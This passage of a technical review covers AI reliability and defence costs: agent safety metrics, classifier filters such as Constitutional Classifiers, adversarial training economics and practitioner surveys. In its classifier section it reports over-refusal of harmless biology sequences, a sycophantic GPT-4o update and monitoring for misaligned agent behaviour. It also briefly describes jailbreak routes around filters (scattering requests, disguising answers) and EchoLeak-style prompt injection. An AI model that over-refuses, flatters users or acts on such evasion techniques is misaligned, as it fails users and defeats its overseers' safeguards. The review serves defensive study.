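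Safety is not part of the overall reliability score. Rabanser and colleagues kept it separate because a rare catastrophe can disappear in an average. Their safety score is

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}$$

where severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that causes serious harm in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety in the average would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85.

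Even on its own, the safety score can hide the worst failures. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks gets 0.99, the same score as an agent with serious violations in 1%, although deleting a customer's records is surely more than four times as bad as a small breach of procedure. The counts of serious violations are therefore more informative than the score. Such violations were rare in the airline tests, where the most common kind of violation was a wrong charge or refund.

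The study has other limits. It covers only two benchmarks, with one arrangement of tools and instructions for each, and the language model that judged safety could make mistakes. The researchers turned off random word choice where possible, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran with their defaults. This may have made some newer models look less consistent than they would have under equal conditions. The companies have released newer models since mid-2026.

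Rabanser and colleagues tested only ordinary variation and accidental faults, not attacks. An agent could therefore do well on all twelve metrics and still follow instructions hidden in an email, as Copilot did in the EchoLeak demonstration. The study also compared finished models, so it cannot show what fine-tuning contributed.

The reliability an agent needs depends partly on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They suggest that organizations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into regular use, much as aircraft need certification. Like NIST, they let each organization choose the levels.

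### Recovery and control after a failure

Pan and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2026 and added two dimensions to the four that Rabanser and colleagues use. They consider the two new dimensions important for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Possible measures include the average times to detect and repair a failure, and how often returning to an earlier state works. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was fairly recoverable by these measures, since the company noticed the problem and restored the previous version within days. Meta couldn't do this for all copies of Prompt Guard, because it couldn't replace the ones people had already downloaded. Restoring a model also doesn't undo irreversible actions, such as sending confidential material to a stranger.

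Governability is the ability to audit a system's decisions and constrain them over time. This includes tracing where the system's information came from and deleting data when the law or a customer requires it. Fine-tuning can make deletion difficult, because erasing a customer's file from a database doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. The company may have to retrain the model without that file.

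Both dimensions depend heavily on the system around the model. An agent can become much easier to control, without any change to its weights, if a separate program checks every payment before it goes through. Pan and colleagues recommend that the agent be unable to disable or alter this program. They also recommend matching the response to the severity of the risk, from extra logging to a pause, a request for human approval or a complete shutdown.

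Operators can't show whether a system is becoming more reliable unless they also record how much they use it. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with reports from self-driving car tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The data contain 479 disengagements from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, where a disengagement means that a car left autonomous mode. Dividing the number of disengagements by the distance driven gives a rate that a company can follow from month to month.

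Waymo's disengagement rate at first seemed to fall by about 2% a month under a standard statistical model in which events occur independently. But Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as expected under that model, and after a correction for the extra variation, the decline was no longer distinguishable from zero. Cruise and Pony AI still showed an improvement, while Zoox's rate stayed flat. These trends are a poor guide to which cars were safest, because a disengagement is not a crash and a cautious company may have more disengagements.

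Pan and colleagues argue that test results support a claim of reliability only for the exact configuration tested. A company that changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it searches should record the change and retest whatever could be affected. A new round of fine-tuning could affect all five properties of the clinic's classifier, so the manufacturer would have to measure each one again.

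## Theory and accounting: what separate defences cost

Measuring a model's reliability again after every round of fine-tuning costs money, and so do the defences that keep it reliable. A defence is any measure taken to improve one kind of robustness, whether it changes the training, adds a filter or changes the surrounding system. It can require extra computation in training and on every use, and more work each time the developer tunes the model again. It can also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, cause the system to refuse harmless requests, or make some other property worse. Most studies report only one or two of these drawbacks, so a developer who needs several defences has to work out the total.

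### Training and running costs

The tenfold training time that Corso and colleagues reported for adversarial training comes from the attack. Each batch of images went through ten steps of projected gradient descent before the model learned from it, and each step takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary training step.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the computation much higher, at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of conventional training. Both teams cite the same 2018 method. Ten attack steps can't explain a hundredfold increase, so the higher figure either includes other computation, such as many extra runs to find good settings, or is too high for this method. The difference matters to a small company. If ordinary training costs $1,000, adversarial training costs about $10,000 by one estimate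 and from $100,000 to more than $1 million by the other.

An ensemble of five models also needs five times the computation of a single model for every prediction. Corso and colleagues found that the fifth model added little, so a developer could stop at four and save a fifth of that computation. Averaging the models' weights, where that works, leaves only one network to run.

The training required multiplies when a developer combines the defences. An ensemble of five adversarially trained models takes about 50 times as much training as one ordinary model. A company that retrains every quarter would pay for the equivalent of 200 ordinary training runs a year instead of four.

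### Anthropic's classifier filters

Some of the best published data on running costs and over-refusal come from Anthropic, which uses filters to guard its language model Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of fine-tuned language models. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks Claude's answer as it appears and can cut it off. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that extract detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

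The filters added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 in every million requests. With them, the system refused more than 95% of artificial jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The study's better-known result, that participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on attacks without finding a universal jailbreak, came from tests of an earlier prototype that refused many more requests.

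Anthropic's next version needed far less compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first found ways around the old filters. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking material, or have Claude disguise its answer to look harmless on its own. The researchers then replaced the pair of filters with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, which took about 50% more compute to run.

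Checking traffic in two stages then reduced the computation needed. A small classifier checks everything and passes anything suspicious, about 10% of traffic, to a larger one. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing, so it adds almost no computation. The final system needs less than a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier. If the old pair added 23.7% to the computation, the single classifier would add about 36% and the final system just under 1%. *Exstill* (2026) reports a similar estimate from Anthropic, roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4. In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

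The evidence that the newer filters are also more robust is weaker. People paid to attack the old pair found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, while those attacking the single classifier found two in 226,000. The second rate is about half the first, but with only two vulnerabilities the difference could easily be due to chance. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Expert attackers had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

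Some users can also face a high refusal rate even when the average is low. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether language models would screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. These refusals may not come from filters like Anthropic's, but they show why a biologist could face a higher refusal rate than Anthropic measured across all its traffic.

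A filter built as a separate classifier can often stay as it is when the model is fine-tuned again, because it reads only text. A linear probe reads the model's internal activations, which fine-tuning changes, so the developer would have to check the probe after each round of tuning and probably retrain it.

Companies also pay for monitoring other than filters. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI checks all tool use by its Astra model for signs of misaligned behavior and acknowledges that this takes significant compute, but the paper gives no figure.

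### How filters add up

Suppose a company installs several filters and blocks a request if any of them objects. If filter $i$ wrongly blocks a share $f_i$ of legitimate requests, and the filters make their mistakes independently, the share blocked overall is

$$F = 1 - \prod_i (1 - f_i)$$

Three filters that each block 1% of legitimate requests together block $1 - 0.99^3$, or 2.97%, if their errors are independent. The total would be 3% if they never blocked the same legitimate requests and 1% if they always did.

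The protection from several filters depends heavily on how much their misses overlap, as it did with the backup cancer classifier. If each of three filters misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and the company is paying for two filters that add no protection.

Anthropic's two-stage design works the other way round, since the first stage can only pass an exchange to the second, not refuse it. This keeps false refusals low even if the first stage is oversensitive. But an attack gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage independently missed 5% of attacks, 9.75% would get through.

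### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff and colleagues built a simple model of whether adversarial robustness is worth its cost. Their equations omit a factor in one place and have a wrong sign in another, so it is safer to rederive the result.

Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model and $z$ the accuracy a company gives up by making it robust. A share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and an error caused by an attacker costs $c_a$. Assume that every attack defeats the ordinary model, and that the robust model is wrong on attacks only as often as on other inputs. The expected costs per prediction are

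$$\text{ordinary: } (1-p)(1-A)\,c_n + p\,c_a$$

$$\text{robust: } (1-p)(1-A+z)\,c_n + p\,(1-A+z)\,c_a$$

Switching to the robust model saves $p(A-z)c_a$ on attacks and costs an extra $(1-p)z\,c_n$ on everything else. Leaving aside the cost of training, the switch pays if

$$z < \frac{p\,c_a\,A}{p\,c_a + (1-p)\,c_n}$$

For an ordinary model that is 95% accurate, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is as follows.

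| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attacker's error costs the same | Costs 10 times as much | Costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.095 points | 0.94 points | 8.6 points |
| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 48 points |
| 10% | 9.5 points | 50 points | 87 points |

Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building a robust model, and the left-hand column supports them. The right-hand column fits a bank better. Raff and colleagues point out that a bank can often recover a loan it approved by mistake, but not once a fraudster has moved the money abroad.

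They also write that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but the formula implies the opposite. The tolerable loss rises with $A$ because an attack does more damage to a model that would otherwise have been right.

Training adds a fixed cost $D$, which the company has to recover over the number of predictions $N$ that it makes before training the model again:

$$N\,\bigl[p(A-z)\,c_a - (1-p)\,z\,c_n\bigr] > D$$

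Suppose every error costs $1, 1% of inputs are attacks, and robustness lowers accuracy from 95% to 94.5%. The robust model then saves 0.45 cents per prediction. If adversarial training turns a $1,000 job into a $10,000 one, the company breaks even after 2 million predictions. If it costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary training, the company breaks even after 22 million to 222 million predictions. The disagreement about training costs could therefore determine whether adversarial training pays off for a company with a few million customers.

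### Testing the assumptions

Attacks on an ordinary model do not always succeed. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. At a 33% success rate, the tolerable losses in the table shrink to less than a third. With 1% attacks and equal costs, a robust model could then give up only 0.28 points of accuracy.

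The assumption about the robust model is too generous. Adversarially trained models still fail on many attacks, so a company gives up accuracy and gets only part of the protection. In their text, Raff and colleagues go further and assume that no attack on the robust model succeeds, although their equation doesn't require this.

The weakest assumption is that the company knows $p$ and that $p$ stays constant. In much of the table, a tenfold error in $p$ changes the tolerable loss almost tenfold. Raff and colleagues suggest having people carefully check a random sample of predictions to put an upper limit on how common attacks are. If reviewers who would recognize any attack check 1,000 predictions and find none, the company can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about 0.3%. But if a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, a share of 0.3% would still justify giving up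 22 points of accuracy. The audit would have to be much larger to rule out the need for a robust model.

Even a large audit covers only past inputs. Someone who finds an input that gets a fraudulent payment approved can soon submit it again and tell others about it. How common attacks are depends partly on how well they work, so a company that leaves a vulnerability unfixed because it has seen few attacks may start to see more.

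### Measures outside the model

Raff and colleagues argue mainly that a company can often make attacks rarer or less useful without changing the model. It can require a credit card or a registered key before anyone submits inputs, and add human-written rules that an attacker would also have to satisfy. Retraining on a schedule also helps, because an attack designed for the old model may fail on the new one. To guard against tampering with the training data, the company can digitally sign each example together with its label, so that any later change can be detected.

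Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases that other sources had described as real or practical attacks. In one, criminals in China used stolen photographs and faked video to get past a tax office's facial recognition system and obtained $77 million with false invoices. A more robust face classifier might have helped, but Raff and colleagues argue that fingerprints, or registration in person followed by a cryptographic key, would have been better. In another, researchers designed a printed patch to wear on a hat to make facial recognition fail. Raff and colleagues point out that a guard would notice the patch.

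Only two of the eight cases led to a recommendation for robust machine learning. In one, researchers got malware past the antivirus product Cylance by adding text that the product associated with trusted software. They could study the detector for as long as they liked because the company distributed it to customers. In the other, a facial recognition company had exposed its code and training data through a misconfigured web service. In both cases outsiders could learn a great deal about the model, as they can about any model fine-tuned from a public one.

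These cheaper measures also have drawbacks. Requiring registration turns away some legitimate users, and audits cost money. Some measures also suit a business better than a free public service, which can't easily ask every visitor for identification.

The main objection is that attackers adapt, and Raff and colleagues accept it. They write that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They advise every company to include robustness in its long-term plans, and consider it urgent for governments, banks and companies whose models end up in other companies' products. Attackers can adapt quickly. Within about a year, Anthropic's researchers had documented two new kinds of attack that evaded the company's filters, a defence outside the model.

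Attackers who adapt by disguising every answer get worse answers. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of these attacks to difficult science questions, Claude's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that a better-designed attack could reduce accuracy less.

Raff and colleagues also wrote their paper before most attacks on deployed chat assistants. They argue that attacks are rare because attacking takes a lot of knowledge and effort. That was reasonable for image classifiers in 2023, but anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chat assistant, and a stranger can attempt prompt injection by sending an email.

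A filter that detects adversarial images may be no easier to build than a robust model. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) proves that a detector that works against changes of size $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that resists changes of size $\epsilon/2$. Given an image that may have been altered, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of it for an image the detector accepts and returns the model's label for that image. The search will succeed because the original image lies within that distance. The image it finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, where the detector accepts only images that the model labels correctly.

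The search would take far too long to use in practice, but the proof gives a way to judge claims about detectors. The reported results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier much more robust than any that existed. A buyer should be as skeptical of such a detector as of a claim to have solved adversarial robustness.

### Defences that conflict or combine

A defence can also increase a risk that its developer wasn't measuring. In *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) review such side effects and trace many of them to overfitting and memorization. A defence that ties a model more closely to its training examples makes it easier for others to learn about those examples. Adversarial training, for instance, can make it easier to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, so a hospital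 that used it to protect a classifier could weaken its patients' privacy.

Some defences conflict with each other. Szyller and Asokan had earlier studied techniques that let owners prove that someone copied their model or its data. Several of these worked badly alongside adversarial training or differential privacy, which adds randomness to protect individual records. Redesigning the proof of ownership removed the conflict with differential privacy but not the one with adversarial training.

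Testing every combination of defences would take a lot of work. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes a way to predict which defences work together. The method was right for 81% of 30 combinations that nobody had tried before. It can help narrow the options, but a developer would still have to test the combination they chose.

Other defences work better together. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) combined adversarial training with a separate attack detector. The detector relies on the classifier's margin, which is roughly how far an image is from the point where the classifier would change its answer. Adversarial training widens the margins of ordinary images, so the detector caught more attacks for the same number of false alarms. The developer still has to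 implement both defences, but the first makes the second more effective.

Even methods with the same aim may not combine well. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) introduces a training method that improves calibration and out-of-distribution detection. It lists combining this method with several existing calibration techniques as a limitation, because training on several losses at once led to complex interactions.

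### Methods that target several properties at once

A single method that improved several properties would avoid some of these conflicts and might take fewer resources than separate defences. Corso and colleagues found that the properties are largely independent of one another, which suggests that such a method is possible, but its effect on each property would still have to be measured. Three methods show the progress so far. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) introduced CaRot. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) trained small add-ons for models that handle several kinds of data. *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) introduced GRACE. The table shows which of the five properties each team measured in its main experiments.

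| Method | Accuracy on familiar data | Shift robustness | Adversarial robustness | Calibration | Out-of-distribution detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRot | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Liao and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, but see below | No | No |
| GRACE | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

**CaRot**, which scored slightly below TRACER on shifted images, fine-tunes CLIP by matching pictures with captions, as in its pre-training. It adds the recent-weights teacher to discourage overconfidence, and a penalty on the last image layer to encourage its features to carry different information from one another. These are the results for a mid-sized CLIP model, with averages over five shifted versions of ImageNet.

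| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on shifted sets | Calibration error on ImageNet | Calibration error on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3% | 58.4% | 0.057 | 0.074 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.5% | 57.5% | 0.088 | 0.219 |
| Lipsum-FT, an earlier robust method | 83.3% | 61.0% | 0.038 | 0.091 |
| CaRot | 83.1% | 62.6% | 0.047 | 0.079 |

Ordinary fine-tuning almost tripled the calibration error on shifted images, and CaRot removed most of the increase. Nearly all of CaRot's improvement came from its teacher. Without the teacher or the penalty, the caption-matching model had 59.4% accuracy on the shifted sets and a calibration error of 0.184. Adding the teacher alone raised accuracy to 62.3% and reduced the calibration error to 0.077. Adding the penalty as well raised accuracy by another 0.3 points and made calibration very slightly worse.

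The penalty comes from a theorem by Oh and colleagues, which bounds the error on shifted data by a sum that includes $d/\sigma_{\min}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix. They scale each feature to have a variance of 1, so the singular values average 1, the smallest is at most 1, and the term is at least $d$. The error can never be more than 1, so the bound as printed rules nothing out. In their experiments, models with a lower value of the bound tended to have smaller errors, so it may still be a useful guide to training.

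A more recent method, *M-PFT* (2026), also improves calibration under distribution shift. It adjusts the prompts given to a fine-tuned CLIP-style model. This cut the average calibration error from 0.029 to 0.0195 on categories absent from the model's training.

Liao and colleagues' method takes much less computation than most adversarial training. They started with models that map images, video, sound and other data into one shared set of features. They froze these models and used adversarial examples to train only small networks on top. All the training took less than 100 hours on one consumer graphics card. "Calibration" in the paper's title refers to this adjustment, not to confidence.

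The reported robustness is hard to believe. One version was 74.5% accurate on ordinary thermal images, but 93.0% accurate under an attack that could change each value by up to 2/255, and 98.6% accurate when the limit was 8/255. An attacker with a higher limit can make every change that one with a lower limit can, so accuracy under a properly run attack cannot rise as the limit increases.

The explanation may be that the thermal task has only two answers, person or background. If the attack reliably pushes the frozen model toward the wrong answer, the small network can learn to recognize the attack and reverse the answer. If so, an attacker who took the small network into account could defeat it. The same version's accuracy also fell from 82.9% to 63.8% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and from 71.8% to 31.0% on three-dimensional shapes. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address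 data from outside the models' usual domains.

**GRACE** targets the most demanding combination of the three, accuracy on familiar, shifted and attacked images together. It fine-tunes CLIP with LoRA. For each batch, it creates adversarial images with ten steps of projected gradient descent, then searches for small changes to the LoRA weights that would also raise the loss. Training the model to do well despite both kinds of change should make it less sensitive to either.

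GRACE also compares three sets of features for each image: those of the original, those of the attacked version, and those the model produces when its weights are disturbed. It treats each set as an arrow and penalizes the volume of the box that the three arrows span. This volume is close to zero when all three agree, but also when only two do, so the penalty alone does not force the features of an attacked image to match those of the original.

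Chopra and colleagues fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet with GRACE and with earlier methods. The attack in the last column could change each pixel by up to 4/255.

| Method | ImageNet | Three shifted sets | Two sets of hard photographs | ImageNet under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 63.4% | 55.6% | 35.3% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9% | 56.0% | 25.8% | 0.0% |
| Weight interpolation | 70.2% | 56.1% | 36.2% | 0.0% |
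| TeCoA, adversarial fine-tuning | 52.5% | 37.2% | 7.5% | 24.4% |
| PMG-AFT, adversarial fine-tuning | 58.2% | 41.6% | 10.6% | 26.8% |
| GRACE | 74.2% | 54.4% | 22.7% | 25.4% |

A separate defence against attack can reduce a model's accuracy on other images. The two earlier adversarial methods left the model less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures than before any fine-tuning, and much less accurate on the unaltered hard photographs. GRACE gained about as much robustness to attack while losing 0.7 points of ImageNet accuracy. It is still less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on both kinds of shifted data, and 12.6 points less accurate on the hard photographs than the model before fine-tuning.

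The paper's abstract reports a slightly better result for GRACE than this on shifted data, 57.0% compared with 57.4% for the untouched model, but those averages include eight other datasets of things such as flowers, cars and pets. The result under attack may also be too high, because the researchers used only one of the four attacks in the standard test suite.

The break-even model can now use measured figures. If $g$ is the accuracy under attack that a defence adds, the defence pays when

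$$\frac{c_a}{c_n} > \frac{(1-p)\,z}{p\,g}$$

If attacks make up 1% of inputs, TeCoA is worth using only if an error caused by an attack costs at least 91 times as much as an ordinary error. The threshold is 62 times for PMG-AFT and 2.5 times for GRACE. These thresholds leave out the cost of training and assume that every attacker has full access to the model and that the images are like ImageNet's. Even so, GRACE would make adversarial robustness worthwhile for many companies that could not have justified it with the earlier methods.

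Two other papers also report a better balance between robustness to attack and accuracy. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) applies CLIP's original training recipe to adversarial examples, and reports greater robustness on other datasets and under domain shift. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found that robustness and ordinary accuracy depend partly on different layers of the network. Its method, R-Adapt, uses this to add robustness with little loss of accuracy across 18 benchmarks.

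A developer who chose GRACE would still need to handle calibration and out-of-distribution detection. Rescaling the model's confidence would take little compute, and a detector can run alongside the model. But a rescaling fitted to ordinary images may not hold for attacked ones, which GRACE gets wrong about three times in four. The developer would therefore have to measure calibration separately on familiar, shifted and attacked images.

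## Surveys: what practitioners do about reliability

People who build and run AI systems mostly prioritize correct answers. When they describe how they limit failures and attacks, they mention human review, narrow tasks and restricted access more often than changes to a model's training. Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, and little of it concerns models the respondents fine-tuned themselves.

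### Attacks as a low priority

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organizations, mostly in the United States and Europe. All said the security of their AI systems was important to the business, but only six, all large organizations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on machine learning. One security analyst thought such attacks looked "futuristic" and worried more about phishing emails and malware.

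Of the 25 organizations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The paper's introduction says 25 of 28, which contradicts its table. The sample probably overstates how well prepared organizations are in general, since most of those included worked in security-sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and banking, and none was a startup.

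Some organizations left the problem to their suppliers. Ten bought machine learning as an online service, and one interviewee expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Many security analysts assumed that free toolkits such as TensorFlow already resisted attacks, perhaps because large companies published them. A provider can strengthen its own service, but it doesn't know how much a wrong answer would harm each customer or which inputs outsiders can reach, so some of the work stays with the customer.

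Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked each organization which attack would affect it most. Ten chose poisoned training data, and only two chose adversarial examples, which most attack experiments on image classifiers use. The votes add up to 29 for 28 organizations, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The interviews covered only deliberate attacks, so they don't show whether the same organizations were spending money on handling natural shift instead.

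### Reported attacks and reported defences

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports on anonymous questionnaires from 139 people who worked with machine learning. Twenty-four (17.3%) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system at work. Of these, only five described something aimed at the machine learning itself. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary security problems such as the theft of computing power, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

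Even some of the five cases are doubtful. Two people reported image-recognition errors in self-driving cars but weren't sure that anyone had caused them on purpose. Another described job seekers who sent spam to improve their chances, and a fourth gave only a vague account of retrained systems producing false outputs. The clearest case was sabotage by a partner company's employees, who were supposed to label training data but feared that automation would replace them.

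The sample could have biased these figures in either direction. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and through online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests robustness to attack. Nine people who looked at the questionnaire declined because they felt they knew too little or found the topic irrelevant, so those who answered were probably more interested in attacks than most. But as many as 35 were academics without industry experience, who had fewer chances to see an attack on a deployed system.

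Respondents also reported how many of seven protective measures their organizations used, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and procedures for responding to incidents. Organizations used more of these measures if they had experienced a circumvention, expected to become a target or had more experience with AI. Organization size made no significant difference. Respondents who said they knew about attacks on machine learning also reported more measures.

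These are correlations, so they don't show that an attack leads a company to buy defences. A company with a good incident procedure may notice more attacks, and someone who knows the subject may recognize more of the measures already in place. Most of the named measures are organizational, so a company could use several of them without making its model more robust.

People who dismissed adversarial examples usually gave reasons to do with their own system. Eleven said an attacker could not get the necessary data, ten said the attack did not apply to their use, and seven doubted that anyone would bother. Only four said they already had a defence. Some of this reasoning is sound, since attackers can't reach every system's inputs. But five respondents confused the inputs a model receives in use with its training data, so they may have been ruling out a different attack.

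Stated concern is also a noisy measure. To test it, Grosse and colleagues included an invented attack in their survey, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. On average, respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some were highly concerned about it.

A more recent study adds little about what companies do. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni network. Those with a background in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. With so few people, this contrast is fragile. One of the security results had a p-value of 0.035 and one of the machine-learning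 results had 0.056, which are close together but on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. The academic half of the study tested whether hacking exercises interest students in adversarial machine learning, so it doesn't compare how the two groups would spend a budget.

### How teams keep AI agents reliable

The best recent account of working systems is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that ran AI agents for real users. They also surveyed 306 practitioners online and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in production or a pilot. Every survey question was optional, so the percentages come from fewer than 86 answers.

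| Choice | How common it was | Reasons the teams gave, or examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 74% of 31 survey answers | Simple automatic checks can't judge tasks such as customer support or compliance |
| Few steps without a person | 68% of 60 survey answers had a limit of about ten | Hard problems, unpredictable planning and delay |
| A fixed sequence of tasks | 16 of 20 teams | Easier to control, with experts involved |
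| Restricted access | Several teams | One agent writes bug reports but cannot change the live system |
| A model used as supplied | 14 of 20 teams | Tuning takes work, and a new base model means doing it again |
| An old model kept alongside the new one | At least one team | The new model could break existing workflows |

The supplied models had already been post-trained, so these teams had only decided against adding another round themselves. A supplier's update could still cause them trouble because they had written their instructions and tests around the old model's behavior. One team therefore ran both the old and new versions, which also gave it a fallback.

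Human review is practical partly because most of these systems don't have to respond immediately. Two thirds of survey respondents allowed response times of minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 teams could run their agents in the background. An agent that prepares an insurance request can leave it for a clinician to approve, but a voice agent can't pause mid-sentence for an expert to review its answer. Of the four teams with strict time limits, three fine-tuned a model and the fourth used techniques such as caching earlier results.

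The cost of people's time affected these choices more than the cost of computing. The teams said that running a powerful model cost little compared with paying the doctors or senior engineers who would otherwise do the work. Building tests was expensive, however, and in regulated fields experts could take months to collect and label the data. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. A/B tests can miss faults that users like at first, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

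At least two teams reduced the amount of expert review by having another language model rate its confidence in each answer. Experts checked the answers with low ratings and a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because a badly calibrated model will give some wrong answers high ratings, but it is better for estimating the number of errors than for catching them. Suppose 900 answers a day get a high rating, nine of them are wrong, and experts check a random 5% of the 900. Their chance of finding at least one of the nine errors that day is about 37%.

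### The six teams that tuned their own models

Five of the 20 teams fine-tuned models on examples, and a sixth used a model trained with reinforcement learning. Two of the five did it routinely because knowledge of a particular business improved the results. The other three did it only for some corporate clients, when they had suitable data and the benefit justified the cost. Four of the five combined their fine-tuned models with off-the-shelf models, so the whole system might not fail if the fine-tuned model did.

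The paper doesn't compare how tuned and untuned models were tested, but its anonymous case numbers make it possible to pick out the six teams and follow most of them:

- A team whose agent maintains infrastructure let it explore freely, but only in an isolated environment, and used software tests to check its changes before they went live.
- A team with voice agents customized each one for a client, which ruled out a standard test set, so it used A/B tests and the clients' feedback.
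- Two teams, one of which had built a human-resources agent, relied on expert review while they built test sets from scratch.
- The team with the reinforcement-learning model worked on scientific discovery and had trouble with correctness as its tasks became more complex, a problem that often led teams to add human checks.

Three of the six teams that tuned models had incomplete test coverage, compared with four of the other 14. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues define reliability as the probability of running without failure for a given time in a given environment, so their results don't show whether these teams measured calibration or robustness to distribution shift separately.

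A team that builds an image classifier for hospitals usually has to fine-tune. It can still use human review, narrow the range of permitted images, or return to the previous version, none of which requires a more robust network.

### Priorities, budgets and responsibility

In the same survey, 38% of practitioners ranked "core technical performance" as their top priority in developing agents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The first category combines reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users, so the result doesn't show which of the three they prioritized most. In interviews, teams said they put quality and correctness ahead of security and expected the system's design, such as read-only access, to provide much of the protection.

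Read-only access stops an agent from deleting a database but not from disclosing what it reads, as in the EchoLeak attack. Agents that retrieve confidential data, as 69% of those surveyed did, also need limits on where their output can go.

Teams' reasons for building agents help explain this order of priorities. Eighty percent built them to increase productivity and only 12% to reduce risk. A team can measure saved time within weeks, but a defence against a rare attack may show no benefit for years. The break-even model can put a value on such a defence only if the team has the required estimates.

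In polls by BSI, the British standards organization, 43% of business leaders said that spending on AI had taken resources from other projects, according to SecurityBrief UK. That figure covers every kind of project, so it doesn't show how many of the projects that lost resources were defences.

Large companies increasingly say that someone senior is responsible for AI. *KPMG* (The Datatech Times, 2026) reports that 54% of organizations in a KPMG poll for the third quarter of 2026 made top executives accountable for AI, as did 64% in the UK. But naming an executive doesn't guarantee that the staff can act. When ISACA, an association for people in IT security, audit and risk, polled professionals in Europe in 2026, 59% didn't know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 21% said it could do so within half an hour. TechRadar's *Over half of UK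 businesses have no idea how fast they could stop AI in a crisis* adds that 20% were unsure who was responsible when AI failed.

A survey respondent who doesn't know how fast a system can be stopped may have a colleague who does. But a plan to withdraw a faulty model protects nobody if the person who discovers the fault can't find that colleague. A timed rehearsal would be better evidence of how fast the system can be stopped than a survey answer.

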